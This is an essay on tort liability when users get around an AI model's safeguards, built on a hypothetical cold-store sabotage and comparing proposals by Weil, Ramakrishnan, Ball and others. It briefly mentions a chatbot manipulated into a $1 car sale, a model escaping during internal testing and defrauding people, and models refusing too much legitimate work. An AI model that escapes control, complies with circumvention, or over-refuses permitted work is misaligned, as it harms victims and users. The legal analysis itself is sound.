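The most unusual part of Weil's proposal is the punitive damages, which would let courts charge a developer in smaller cases for the risk of a disaster too large for it to pay for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model able to attack industrial equipment has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of the damages, so liability would give it no reason to prevent the other $90 million of expected harm. If the same model also caused about one cold-store attack a year,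 Weil would let a court add some of that $90 million to the damages for the cold store.

Weil acknowledges that a developer might respond by preventing small, embarrassing incidents and leaving the risk of disaster as it was. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A better filter on commands to industrial equipment would probably meet that condition, but a block on refrigeration controls alone would not. Weil also concedes that liability can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents.

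Judges would have trouble adopting strict liability under existing law. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be part of the activity itself, not the result of improper use. This precedent gives less protection to the developer of a hosted model, because the developer runs the model every time someone uses it and so resembles a blaster more than a seller of dynamite.

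Another difficulty is that an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous under the American Law Institute's current *Restatement*. The rule would therefore become harder to apply as more companies develop models that can hack, even though the danger would have spread. Legislators could remove both obstacles. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) suggests that they announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first suitable case arises.

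Someone would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens unaided would qualify and that sending email efficiently would not. But he asks how a court should classify a model that finds security flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. He thinks the sensible way to decide is by how much risk the capability creates, which courts already weigh in negligence cases.

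A legislature could probably draw a workable line around the worst cases, such as models that can attack infrastructure with little human help. Whether the cold-store model crossed that line would depend on its full capabilities, not on the size of this loss. Much other misuse would clearly fall outside it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes users who manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. Agreeing to a bad price is not an abnormally dangerous capability, so the dealer would have to rely on ordinary law.

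### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers create benefits they cannot charge for. He first considers a general rule under which the developer pays for every misuse. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and steals its contents. In another, a model makes email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay in either case just because it released the model.

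Neither example involves a defeated safeguard. The tutor taught programming and the email tool sent email, as their developers intended, whereas the cold-store model carried out an attack that its safeguards should have prevented. The examples are therefore good arguments against a general rule, but they do not settle the cold-store case. Weil's narrower rule would probably not cover the tutor or the email tool.

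The argument about benefits does apply to the narrower rule. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a hacking tool enables three attacks a year and helps defenders prevent eight others, and that each attack costs $10 million. Releasing the tool saves society $50 million a year. If the developer earns $20 million from the tool but has to pay $30 million for the attacks, it will withhold the tool. Under negligence law, it would not pay for attacks that reasonable care could not have prevented, so it could afford to offer the tool.

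An English judge took the opposite view in *Powell v Fall* (1880), holding that a person should not use a dangerous machine if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that liability also affects which customers a developer serves and which questions its model answers. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse far too often. He also thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

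Weil would keep strict liability and separately reward the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes doing this with grants, tax credits and prizes.

Ramakrishnan answers that the uses of a general-purpose model are so varied and unpredictable that a government could hardly calculate the right subsidy, and that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choices about particular capabilities. In the hacking-tool example, a developer given a general grant of $50 million would have $50 million if it withheld the tool and $40 million if it offered it. A payment of more than $10 million for offering the tool would change the decision, but Ramakrishnan thinks that running such a scheme would take great expertise and that no legislature is likely to create one soon.

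His rejoinder is more convincing for everyday capabilities than for the few that Weil's narrower rule would cover. No agency could put a price on every answer about medicines, but a government could pay for hospitals and power companies to have access to a hacking tool. Little would be lost, too, if strict liability led the developer to withhold hacking abilities from a delivery planner. However, a judge who adopted strict liability today would do so without the subsidies that Weil's argument relies on.

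### Negligence with an easier route to the jury

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets courts weigh a capability's benefits against its dangers. He leaves open how much liability developers should face for misuse. But he calls it "indefensible" to say they should face none, and cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng's view that only specific applications, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability. For others in the supply chain, such as cloud hosts, he suggests narrower duties, which they might breach only through gross negligence or recklessness.

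Negligence liability can also discourage developers from offering useful capabilities, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for a developer that wins. Ramakrishnan responds that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty. The cold store's owner might then lose before seeing any of the developer's records.

A victim whose claim survives still has to prove carelessness, which the radio host who sued OpenAI failed to do. Ramakrishnan adds that expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many people who understand these systems used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, while independent testers depend on the developers for access.

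He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still accept the developer's evidence that it had taken care. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets juries infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

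Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction, and the definition matters a great deal when a user has defeated a safeguard.

| Definition of a malfunction | Would the cold-store attack count? |
|---|---|
| Behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it | Probably, if there were plain signs of sabotage; doubtful if the employee convinced the model that the work was authorized |
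| Behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or the public | Arguable, since people may not expect every safeguard to hold against a determined user |
| Behavior that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model | Yes, but so would almost every successful circumvention |

The last definition would send nearly every circumvention case to a jury, which conflicts with Ramakrishnan's wish to dismiss many misuse claims early. His reason for the doctrine suggests a narrower reading. He would let juries infer negligence from a clear malfunction because it is strong evidence of negligence. That inference is reasonable after a clumsy circumvention but much weaker after a skilled one, so the owner should need more evidence in the skilled case.

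Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how much liability can achieve. Weil wants tort law to be the centerpiece of AI governance. Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on tort instead. By 2026, he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

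### Protection for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes replacing most liability for misuse with audits. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this immunity for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during internal testing and defrauded people.

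Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying organization. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked an organization's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection from liability. A careful developer could therefore lose protection because of a careless one's mistakes, but it would have a strong reason to avoid a lax organization.

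Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company when a customer misuses electricity. He also imagines apes discovering a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything drinkers did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water. He thinks the usual limits on liability would not protect developers, because almost any misuse of intelligence is foreseeable. He adds that victims tend to sue the richest company, not the most blameworthy one, and that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards.

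The comparison with the phone company is weak in the cold-store case because a phone network transmits a fraudster's words, whereas the model planned and carried out the attack on the refrigeration plant. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his plan, developers could choose whether to accept oversight, but those that declined would have no protection.

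The plan is hardest on victims who never dealt with the developer. Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risks between developers and their customers, in return for a shield against tort claims. A reader objected that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured outsider who has no contract with it. The essay had proposed that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but nobody would negotiate for the cold-store owner. The 2025 plan leaves the owner worse off, because a certified developer would owe nothing unless it was grossly careless.

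Ball answers that audits should prevent more harm, and he offers two softer versions of his proposal. Legislators could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. That would help the victims of a disaster but not the cold store's owner. The Illinois bill would do the reverse, protecting developers only when the harm is enormous. Alternatively, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. The owner already has to prove negligence, so the presumption would hurt the owner much less than full protection would, although it might cancel out the inference that Ramakrishnan wants to let juries draw.

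Ball also notes that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. This supports a compensation fund more than his own plan, which has none. Haykel describes no-fault compensation as a third approach, alongside liability and immunity. A fund could pay the cold store's owner quickly without anyone having to prove fault. But Ramakrishnan questions why a government fund should cover only injuries caused by AI. If the employee had wrecked the refrigeration plant with a wrench, the owner would have had the same loss but could not have claimed from the fund.

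### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey propose applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures, depending on the AI application and the type of harm, rather than one rule for all AI. Over centuries, the common law has moved from many special rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care, but they think AI again needs a variety of rules. Sharkey argued for product liability in her 2024 essay, but in the joint article she and Abraham argue that treating all AI as a product would usually be unworkable.

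They worry less than many scholars that nobody can see why a model did what it did. Courts can judge whether a developer acted reasonably or a design was defective without reconstructing the model's "decision-making". The cold store's owner would have to explain why a reasonable developer would have prevented the attack or how a better design would have stopped it, but not why the model complied.

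One general-purpose model can plan deliveries, discuss symptoms and attack a refrigeration plant, so a developer has to design many of its safeguards before knowing which rule a court will apply. Abraham and Sharkey accept that the critical question is whether tort law can apply such different rules to what looks like a single subject. They answer that conventional principles, with minor changes, can resolve many of the problems.

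Sorting cases by the type of failure would work reasonably well for the cold store. A court would treat a weak filter as a question of product design and an unread alert as a question of negligence. But the court could not use this method to decide when to impose strict liability.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes holding companies strictly liable for physical harm when they can avoid it most cheaply, when consumers have little reason to avoid risky products, and when the remaining risk is insurable and does not harm many people at once. Consumers have little reason to avoid risky AI partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using it.

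The cold store fits these conditions poorly. The logistics firm's liability insurer can charge it more if it uses AI carelessly. Many losses may also occur at once, because one new way around the safeguards could work for many users in the same week. Logue's reasoning therefore fits a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice better than it fits deliberate sabotage.

### The American Law Institute's draft

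The American Law Institute is also working on principles for AI, a project its governing council approved in October 2024. The project page, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" that the project aims to develop to help courts, regulators and technologists. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the institute will later consider whether AI needs a more comprehensive approach.

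An online meeting on June 26, 2026, covered the latest draft to reach the project's advisers, according to the meeting notice, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute shares these drafts only with participants, so its position on deliberate misuse is not yet public.

According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes into Focus*, the project's reporter, the scholar responsible for the drafting, is Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The project page lists Ramakrishnan directly after him. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that mainstream theory is biased toward strict liability for companies that distribute AI. Since both men are skeptical of broad strict liability and the project is based on existing doctrine, the principles will probably rely mainly on negligence and product defects. Courts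 would not have to follow them, but judges with few precedents may well find them persuasive.

### Who would pay for the spoiled food

The proposals differ most when both the logistics firm and the developer took reasonable care. In version A, where the employee was trying to win business, the firm can be vicariously liable under any of the liability proposals. In version B, where he acted on a private grudge, Ramakrishnan and Ball would leave the owner with almost the whole loss, while Weil would make the developer pay.

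The table assumes that the court applies the purpose test to the firm, that the model's hacking ability counts as abnormally dangerous, and that the developer is certified under Ball's plan. The employee is also liable except where a fund pays, but he has only $200,000.

| Proposal | Version A, both companies careful | Version B, both companies careful | If the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
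| Weil: strict liability for dangerous capabilities | Developer and firm | Developer | Developer pays either way; punitive damages depend on the wider risk |
| Ramakrishnan: negligence | Firm | Employee only | Developer also pays |
| Ball: protection for certified developers | Firm | Employee only | Developer pays only if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Abraham and Sharkey: rules that vary with the harm | Firm, plus the developer if the court chooses strict liability | Developer if the court chooses strict liability; otherwise employee only | Developer also pays |
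| No-fault fund, as described by Haykel | Fund | Fund | Fund |

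## What does each allocation lead firms to spend on safety?

A company that must pay for the spoiled food has a reason to prevent the next attack only if the payment is large enough to justify a better safeguard. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows which rules make it large enough.

Suppose an attack like the one on the cold store causes $10 million of harm, and there is a 2% chance each year that one of the developer's users will carry one out. Spending an extra $50,000 a year on safeguards would cut the chance to 1%, and an extra $100,000 would cut it to 0.8%.

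Society bears both the cost of the safeguards and the average yearly harm. With no extra spending, the total is $200,000 a year (2% of $10 million). With $50,000 of spending, it is $150,000 ($50,000 for safeguards plus $100,000 of harm). With $100,000 of spending, it is $180,000, because the second $50,000 prevents only $20,000 of harm. Spending $50,000 is therefore best for society.

The developer instead adds the cost of the safeguards to the damages it expects to pay, and chooses the safeguards that make the total lowest.

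| Rule | Total if it spends nothing | Total if it spends $50,000 | Total if it spends $100,000 | Developer spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $200,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence, with $50,000 as reasonable care | $200,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Liability for a 15% share | $30,000 | $65,000 | $112,000 | Nothing |
| Complete defense if the user circumvented a safeguard | $0 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
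| Strict liability, but the developer has only $2 million | $40,000 | $70,000 | $116,000 | Nothing |
| Liability only for what a user with $1 million cannot pay | $180,000 | $140,000 | $172,000 | $50,000 |

The $50,000 safeguard lowers the chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, it saves the developer money only if an attack would cost the developer more than $5 million. Under negligence, the threshold is $2.5 million, because buying the safeguard eliminates the developer's expected liability instead of halving it. A 15% share of the loss is $1.5 million, which is below both thresholds.

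How a court divides the loss can therefore change what a developer spends, even if the developer's share of the fault stays the same. In the earlier example, the developer was 15% at fault but owed $3.675 million after the court reallocated what the employee could not pay. Under negligence, a developer facing that bill would spend the $50,000, because that would remove an expected liability of $73,500 a year.

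The threshold also matters for voluntary schemes such as Ball's, which protects certified developers from liability for misuse. If certification required the $50,000 safeguard, a developer that expected to pay only $30,000 a year in damages would be better off uncertified. Such a scheme attracts developers only if they would otherwise face substantial liability.

A lawsuit can also damage a developer's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that this risk deters companies more than the money they might lose in the suit. Suppose an attack also cost the developer $4 million in lost customers. A developer with a 15% share would then stand to lose $5.5 million and would buy the safeguard, while one with a complete defense would stand to lose only $4 million and would still spend nothing.

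### Developers that cannot pay

Ten million dollars is a small sum for the largest developers, but it could bankrupt a start-up. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. For that person, a $100,000 liability is no worse than a $30,000 one. A developer with $2 million likewise treats a $10 million loss as a $2 million loss, so strict liability gives it too little reason to buy the safeguard.

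Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take gradually more. Under negligence, people start taking proper care at asset levels below the harm they might cause, because doing so frees them from liability entirely. Suppose the developer has $3 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $60,000 a year without the safeguard and $80,000 with it, so it would spend nothing. Under negligence, it would buy the safeguard, because spending $50,000 would remove the $60,000 expected loss. A developer with $2 million would spend nothing under either rule.

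Ramakrishnan relies on this result to argue against strict liability for AI disasters. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. They cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and reduce the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% respectively. He writes that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive programs.

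His figures support that for the $50 million program but not for the $200 million one. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the cheapest program, which has an expected cost of $60 million, over the middle one, which would cost it $75 million. If a court accepted the middle program as reasonable care, the developer would switch to it, because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages. The most expensive program is by far the best for society, but if a court required it, the developer would go back to the cheapest, because risking its $5 billion has a lower expected cost than spending $200 million on safety. Negligence therefore helps with large disasters only up to a point. If a court requires more care than the risk of losing its assets would lead the developer to take, the developer may take less care.

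Insurance could make up for a developer's lack of assets, but Shavell showed that people with few assets have little reason to buy it, because part of the premium covers losses they would not otherwise pay. The developer with $2 million expects to lose $40,000 a year uninsured, while the safeguard and full cover at a fair price would together cost it $150,000.

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem if insurers can tell how careful each customer is. If an insurer charged $200,000 without the safeguard and $100,000 with it, the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could then do more harm than good, because an uninsured developer at least fears losing its own money. Shavell expected insurers to find behavior harder to check than equipment. An insurer could fairly easily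 confirm that a developer has installed a filter but would struggle to judge how carefully the staff read alerts.

He also suggested extending liability to others who can control the person causing the harm, regulating safety directly, and using criminal penalties. The threat of prison matters especially for the cold-store employee, who has far too little money for damages to deter him. Regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the risks, and it does not make a developer pay for harm that still occurs after the developer complies.

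### Users who cannot pay

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Hay and Spier studied products, such as guns, that a buyer can use to hurt someone else. They assumed a competitive market in which the manufacturer can make the product safer and the buyer can use it more carefully.

If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to hold only the buyers liable. They will then be careful and pay extra for a safer product because it reduces what they might owe. In the cold-store case, the buyer who can pay is the logistics firm, not the employee. A firm that has to pay for its employees' attacks has a reason to choose a model whose safeguards are hard to defeat, which puts pressure on developers even if they owe nothing. But Hay and Spier assumed that buyers can see how safe a product is. A logistics firm can hardly tell how well a model's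 safeguards would withstand a determined planner, so this pressure may be weak.

Hay and Spier found that buyers who cannot pay in full should pay what they can, with the manufacturer covering the rest. This leaves the buyer some reason to be careful and gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve the product. The last row of the table applies this rule to a user with $1 million. The developer owes the other $9 million and buys the safeguard, as it would for any user with less than $5 million.

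The result can be different when some buyers are much more dangerous than others. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value it at $12.99, and one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If manufacturers owe nothing, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If they have to cover the harm, the price rises to at least $13 and the 99 safe buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyer remains. The benefit to society falls from about $296 per 100 buyers to one cent, even though every buyer valued the product at more than its production cost plus the harm they caused.

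That is a serious objection to making AI developers cover the shortfall, because an attacker may well be willing to pay much more for access than a student or a small charity. But Hay and Spier assumed that manufacturers cannot tell safe buyers from dangerous ones or control how people use the product after the sale. The developer of a hosted model can do some of both by offering ordinary access cheaply, requiring identity checks and higher fees for hacking abilities, and closing suspicious accounts. A developer that has posted its model's weights cannot do any of this. The argument for making developers cover the shortfall is therefore strongest for hosted models with dangerous abilities.

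A similar distortion can arise when some customers can pay for the harm they cause and others cannot. Hay and Spier found that manufacturers would then sell excessively safe products to the customers who can pay, to separate them from the rest. For AI, this could mean a business version of a model that refuses too much legitimate work.

They also left open how many suppliers should be liable. Timothy McVeigh, for example, bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City using fertilizer, diesel fuel from a Conoco service station and a rented Ryder truck. Adding defendants can reduce care. If the developer and the cloud host each owed $4.5 million of the $9 million shortfall, neither would find the $50,000 safeguard worth buying alone, although together they would save money by sharing its cost.

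### Employers that prefer not to look

The arithmetic so far assumes that victims always find out whom to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never reach court from those who cannot pay. The injurers in a cyberattack can easily be the first kind. The cold store's owner might know only that its refrigeration had failed. If victims traced one attack in three to the developer's model, the developer would pay an average of $3.3 million per attack under full strict liability and would spend nothing on the safeguard.

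The company best placed to trace an attack is often one that would have to pay for the harm. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) explains why this can discourage an employer from monitoring its staff. It distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that someone will detect and punish it. The logistics firm takes a preventive measure if it stops planners' accounts from connecting to outside equipment, and a policing measure if it reviews records of what planners asked the model to do.

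Strict liability works well for preventive measures. An employer that has to pay for all the harm will look for the cheapest way to avoid it, and it knows its own business better than a court does. Policing lowers what the employer pays by deterring some employees, but raises it by exposing the employer to liability for wrongs that nobody would otherwise have discovered.

In one numerical example, five employees do wrong if the firm does not monitor them, and each wrong has a one-in-five chance of coming to light. If the firm monitors, only three do wrong, but each wrong has a one-in-two chance of coming to light. Suppose the firm owes $10 million for each wrong that comes to light. Without monitoring, it expects to pay $10 million. With monitoring, it expects to pay $15 million, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will therefore choose not to monitor, although monitoring would prevent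 two wrongs. Doubling the damages would widen the gap, because the firm would expect to pay $20 million in damages without monitoring and $30 million with it.

Excusing firms from liability if they monitor properly would solve this problem. It could also make the monitoring more effective. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a broker whose calls are recorded may doubt that anyone listens to the recordings, but will have more reason to believe it if the firm must listen to avoid liability. However, a firm that owes nothing once it has monitored has less reason to take other precautions or give up risky work. A court also has to know how much monitoring is enough.

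Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a combination, in which firms are always liable but pay much less if they have monitored and reported wrongdoing. In the example, a firm that monitored would pay $20 million for each wrong that came to light, and a firm that did not would pay $50 million. The monitoring firm would expect to pay $30 million, which equals the harm done by three wrongs. The other firm would expect to pay $50 million, so monitoring would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than $20 million. Ordinary damages cannot achieve this because they are limited to the victim's loss, so courts would need to award punitive damages or the government would need to impose fines.

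The logistics firm has reason to fear that its records of employees' sessions could be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman cite the case of the trading firm Princeton Newport, in which the government used the firm's own documents and recorded telephone calls as evidence.

The law on employers handles this problem imperfectly. In version A, where the employee was trying to win business, the firm may have to pay however well it monitored him, so reviewing his sessions could increase what it pays. In version B, where he had a private grudge, the firm pays only if it was careless. This rule encourages monitoring only if courts expect firms to look for warning signs. If courts ask only whether the firm ignored warnings it had seen, a firm can protect itself by not looking for them.

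Still, these perverse effects may be weaker in practice than in the example. The firm needs records for billing and security, its insurer may demand them, and it could use them to prove that an attack came from somewhere else. Monitoring may also let the firm stop an attack before it does any harm, in which case the firm would have no damage to pay for.

### When test results become evidence

Developers face a similar problem with testing. Test records can show that a developer took care, but Ramakrishnan points out that they can also help a victim prove what caused the harm and, if they show that the developer knew of a danger, lead to punitive damages.

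Suppose the developer has not tested its safeguards against attacks on industrial equipment and expects a jury to assign it 15% of the fault, which makes its expected damages $30,000 a year. If it tested, found a weakness and ignored it, a jury might assign it 40%, which would raise its expected damages to $80,000. Fixing the weakness would cost $50,000. A developer that cared only about money would therefore choose not to test.

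Courts can change that result by treating a failure to test as seriously as a failure to act on bad results. If a developer that skipped testing were also assigned 40% of the fault, it would expect to pay $80,000, which is more than the cost of testing and fixing the weakness. New Jersey's design-defect rule has much the same effect, because it treats a manufacturer as having known whatever the trial reveals about its design. Regulators can also require testing. Ramakrishnan notes that the makers of cars, chemicals and many consumer products already answer to agencies with powers over safety and disclosure, while AI developers have no comparable regulator.

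He does not expect strict liability to solve the problem, because evidence of culpability would still increase punitive damages and victims would still have to prove which company's model caused the harm. In his example, a developer might publish a model's weights, even though this is riskier than hosting the model, because victims would find it harder to prove their case. A hosted service can keep logs that link an attack to the model, but someone running a downloaded copy may leave no such trace.

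Using the earlier figures, suppose that a hosted model with the $50,000 safeguard has a 1% chance of causing an attack and that victims can trace 90% of attacks to it. A published model has a 2% chance, and victims can trace 30%. Leaving fees aside, strict liability would cost the developer $140,000 a year for the hosted model and $60,000 for the published one. Under negligence, the careful hosted service would cost $50,000. If courts considered publication careless, the published model would still cost $60,000, so the developer would choose the safer option. But if victims could trace fewer than a quarter of the published model's attacks, publishing would cost the developer less under negligence too.

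### Too much caution, or too little

A developer can also reduce its liability by making its model refuse more requests. Suppose that the $50,000 safeguard wrongly blocks legitimate work worth $60,000 a year, and that the developer loses only $20,000 in fees as a result. Society's total annual costs, including the remaining harm, would then be $210,000 with the safeguard and $200,000 without it. Under strict liability, the developer would install it anyway, because its own costs would fall from $200,000 to $170,000.

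A court deciding a negligence case could consider the blocked work and conclude that reasonable care did not require the safeguard. But the court would hear from the owner of the spoiled food, not from the users whose requests the model refused, so it could easily underestimate the loss from the blocked work.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can also make developers too cautious. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a rule based on care may fail to produce the right behavior if companies cannot predict how courts will apply it. In the original example, suppose juries would find a developer careless in six cases out of ten if it had spent $50,000, but never if it had spent $100,000. Including expected damages, the cheaper safeguards would cost the developer $110,000 a year, so it would choose the more expensive ones. Society would lose $30,000 a year.

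A negligence rule can also make developers too willing to offer a dangerous feature. Suppose a hacking tool earns its developer $120,000 a year before safety costs, and nobody else benefits from it. Even with the best safeguards, it costs society $150,000 a year. Under strict liability, the developer would withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would spend $50,000 on safeguards, owe nothing for the attacks that still happened, and keep the other $70,000.

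Supporters of strict liability, including Weil, emphasize this difference. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release of a product careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply works for a tool with almost no good uses, but it is less convincing for a delivery planner that is also good at hacking, because a court would be reluctant to call its release careless. If the tool were worth more than $30,000 a year to outsiders, such as companies that used it to find their own security weaknesses, withdrawing it would be a mistake.

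### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on how liability affects companies' decisions comes from other industries, and most of it concerns research and new products instead of spending on safety. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability increased the intensity of research and development by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate costs and negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to claims about defective designs.

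The pattern resembles the arithmetic above, in which moderate liability leads a developer to buy the safeguard and very high liability leads it to withdraw a feature. The 15% figure should not be applied to AI, because manufacturers in the 1980s changed their designs slowly, while AI developers already spend heavily on research for competitive reasons. More research also does not necessarily make products safer in either industry.

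Companies that supply polymers to makers of medical implants are in a position closer to that of a developer whose model other companies build into their products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a sudden increase in liability risk for such suppliers in the United States. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups to remove trends common to both. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

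If AI followed the same pattern, making developers liable for misuse might hurt their business customers more than their own research. A developer might stop serving medical or industrial customers, whose products could cause expensive harm, and keep improving its models for everyone else. The comparison is imperfect because a polymer supplier cannot see how patients fare with an implant or change the material afterward. A developer that hosts its model can monitor its customers and improve its safeguards, so it has an alternative to leaving the market.

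Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched product liability lawsuits with new product introductions at leading medical device companies. Companies that had been sued introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies selling the same type of device. But Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other types of device and no slowdown in patenting.

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide might similarly make all developers more cautious about companion chatbots without affecting their coding tools. But the boundary between product types is less clear for AI, because one model may power both. A decline in new products is not necessarily bad for society. Some of the missing devices might have helped patients and others might have injured them, so we cannot tell from the number of new products whether the lawsuits did more harm than good.

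The American private aircraft industry is the most discouraging example for developers. Viscusi writes that victims or their families sued aircraft companies in 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. By the 1990s, the industry had almost stopped production. This supports the fear that liability for users' mistakes can destroy a market, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show how much of the decline liability caused. Pilots' mistakes also differ from deliberate attacks, which a developer may be able to detect while they are happening.

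No reported judgment has yet made an AI developer pay for harm from a circumvented safeguard, so researchers cannot measure how such a payment would change what developers spend on safety. The EU's new directive may provide an early test, because it covers models placed on the market after its rules take effect in December 2026 but generally not older ones. Researchers could compare how quickly developers fix weaknesses in the newer and older models. The comparison would be rough, because developers have other reasons to protect their newest models and often sell the same models in Europe and America.
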